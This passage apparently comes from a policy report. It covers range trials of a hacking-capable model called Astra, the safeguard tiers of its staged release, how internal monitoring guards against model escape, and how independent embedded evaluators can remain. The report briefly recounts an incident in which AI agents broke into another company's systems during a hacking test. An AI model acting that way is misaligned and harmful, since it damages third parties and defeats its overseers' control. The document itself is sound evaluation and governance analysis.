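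Astra developed a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra completed the operating-system attack within 12 hours.

These times make 12 hours a plausible length for a range run, but a hard attack can take much longer. The browser test took 41 hours in total, most of a three-day window. A similar mistake could ruin an entire range trial. Astra could also use up to 64 subagents, helpers that work at the same time, so a comparable range run might need far more server capacity than a single-agent run.

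The browser and operating-system results are mainly evidence about the first condition for the Critical level, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. A range trial would give more evidence about the second, the ability to carry out a complete attack. Because either condition is enough, OpenAI could classify Astra without a range trial. A trial's result could still have helped the company decide who should get which functions, and how soon.

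### Stages differ in safeguards as well as users

OpenAI planned to release Astra's hacking functions more slowly than the rest of the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get advanced cybersecurity access first, followed by more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted users. OpenAI also planned a public version with stricter safeguards, whereas Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to say when the public version would arrive, which left institutes without a date to plan around.

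Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real with the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate on simulated attacks for authorised security testing rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still blocks most of the riskiest work, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader set of advanced hacking tasks.

A range trial should therefore cover at least three versions. The standard version would mostly test the safeguards. The Daybreak Blue version would show what a vetted user, or somebody with a stolen account, could do. A version without safeguards would show what might happen if they all failed.

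The trial needs 60 runs, 20 on each. It takes about 11 working days on five copies of The Last Ones, with the set-up and review times from the earlier examples. A three-week stage would leave the developer four working days to respond.

Testers would still need special access during such a stage. Astra's safeguards may mistakenly pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones, and Axios notes that a flagged task stops if it runs through the API, the connection that software developers use. An institute with an ordinary account could therefore lose many of its runs. The transcripts may also be hard to follow. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from its long simulated hacking runs.

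OpenAI also plans to adjust the safeguards, which it expected to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. On 29 September it added a section to the system card about "dots", always-running agents built on Astra. A model's practical hacking ability can therefore increase after release without further training, so a range result may go out of date.

### What each stage should wait for

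A staged release adds testing time only if the next stage waits for the results. The table sets out one way to arrange this.

| Next stage | Risks that start or grow | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use inside the developer | Unauthorised actions by the model; theft of its weights | Isolation check and early range runs |
| First outside users | Stolen accounts; misuse by vetted users | Ten range runs on the final version |
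| More vetted defenders | More accounts to steal or misuse | The 60-run trial |
| General release | Attempts by many users to get past the safeguards | Repairs and new tests of the safeguards |

Staging helps most in the third row. The 60-run trial can continue while a small group uses the model, and the developer can still limit the next group if the results are bad. With few users, the developer can also check suspicious activity more closely and withdraw access quickly, but it can do neither once somebody has stolen the weights.

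OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra as its safeguards become more precise and its verification, accountability and monitoring become stronger. The plan does not make wider access depend on a result from an outside tester. OpenAI's leadership made the launch decision after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. UK AISI cannot block a later stage, and neither can the US government under its June 2026 order. The European Commission could block one in urgent cases, but an unfinished range trial would give it little evidence of serious risk.

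The developer could make the arrangement more credible by publishing the conditions for each stage in advance. For example, it might promise not to expand Daybreak Blue until an institute has had the model for 11 working days and the developer has answered the institute's findings. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had kept to its schedule, though the institute would not have a veto. Without such a promise, commercial pressure may increase after the first stage, because some customers already have the model and others are waiting for it.

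Delay also harms security. OpenAI argues that defenders need these tools to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and every extra week leaves some defenders without Astra. This is a good reason to test the Daybreak Blue version first and give early access to the organisations with the most important systems. The case for hurrying the general release is weaker because its stricter safeguards block most of this work.

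A release schedule can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while taking a hacking test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra-class models now have to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and OpenAI first deploys them only to staff. This adds an internal stage before the public release, which outside testers miss if they get access only a few weeks before launch.

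### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators have continuing access to a developer's models, ideally from early in training. They would test successive checkpoints and then run a short trial on the final version, instead of doing all their testing in a single pre-release window.

Testing during a staged release would help range trials a lot, because they would no longer need many copies of the range or fast servers. One copy of The Last Ones can complete two 12-hour runs a day, or 20 in ten days. These runs use 200 million tokens a day, or about 2,300 a second, which is the slow server rate that made the trials in earlier examples so difficult. Over three months, the same copy could complete about 180 runs. Staff would have ten days to review each set of 20 transcripts, which takes about three working days.

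The evaluators could also check what happens before a release. After a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. Embedded testers could have watched those evaluations, suggested a range trial immediately and checked whether the company paused the work that didn't meet its new security rules. They would have needed access to internal records as well as the model.

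Continuing access makes it harder for evaluators to remain independent. Those who spend months at a company may come to share its assumptions, and those who help repair a safeguard may later have to judge their own work. If they run tests on the developer's systems, the developer may see the contents of a private range. OpenAI monitors all internal uses of Astra that involve tools, including evaluations. This monitoring protects against another escape, but it could reveal the range's solutions to the people who train the next model.

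An institute could avoid this by keeping the range on its own servers and connecting to the model from there. It would then have to meet the developer's security requirements, and OpenAI has said it will recommend controls to outside testers for riskier evaluations. A secure connection might be worth the effort for an institute that runs many trials, but working within the developer's environment is probably the only practical option for a small evaluator.

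Several terms of an agreement would affect how independent the evaluators are:

- who pays them, and whether the developer can replace them after a bad result
- whether they can publish without the developer's approval
- whether they can report a serious danger directly to a government
- whether they can see every important checkpoint, or only those that the developer selects

Publication is likely to be the most difficult part. METR already needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and an embedded evaluator would learn many more trade secrets. One solution would be to let the developer remove confidential details but not change or delay the conclusions. The evaluator could then state publicly how many range runs it made, which checkpoints it tested, and whether the developer acted on the results.

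There is little public evidence so far that the pledges have changed how governments test models. In its posts up to 26 October, AISI doesn't announce that it has placed staff at either company. The companies may still have acted on the pledges, since they could choose private evaluators or still be negotiating the terms.

Government testing would still be needed alongside private evaluators. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed testers can bring special expertise in national security to their evaluations. They may know, for example, which attacks a hostile state is preparing, and could build a range around those attacks. An embedded private team could do the long series of routine runs, while the institute used its shorter window to test the model on a range the developer had never seen.
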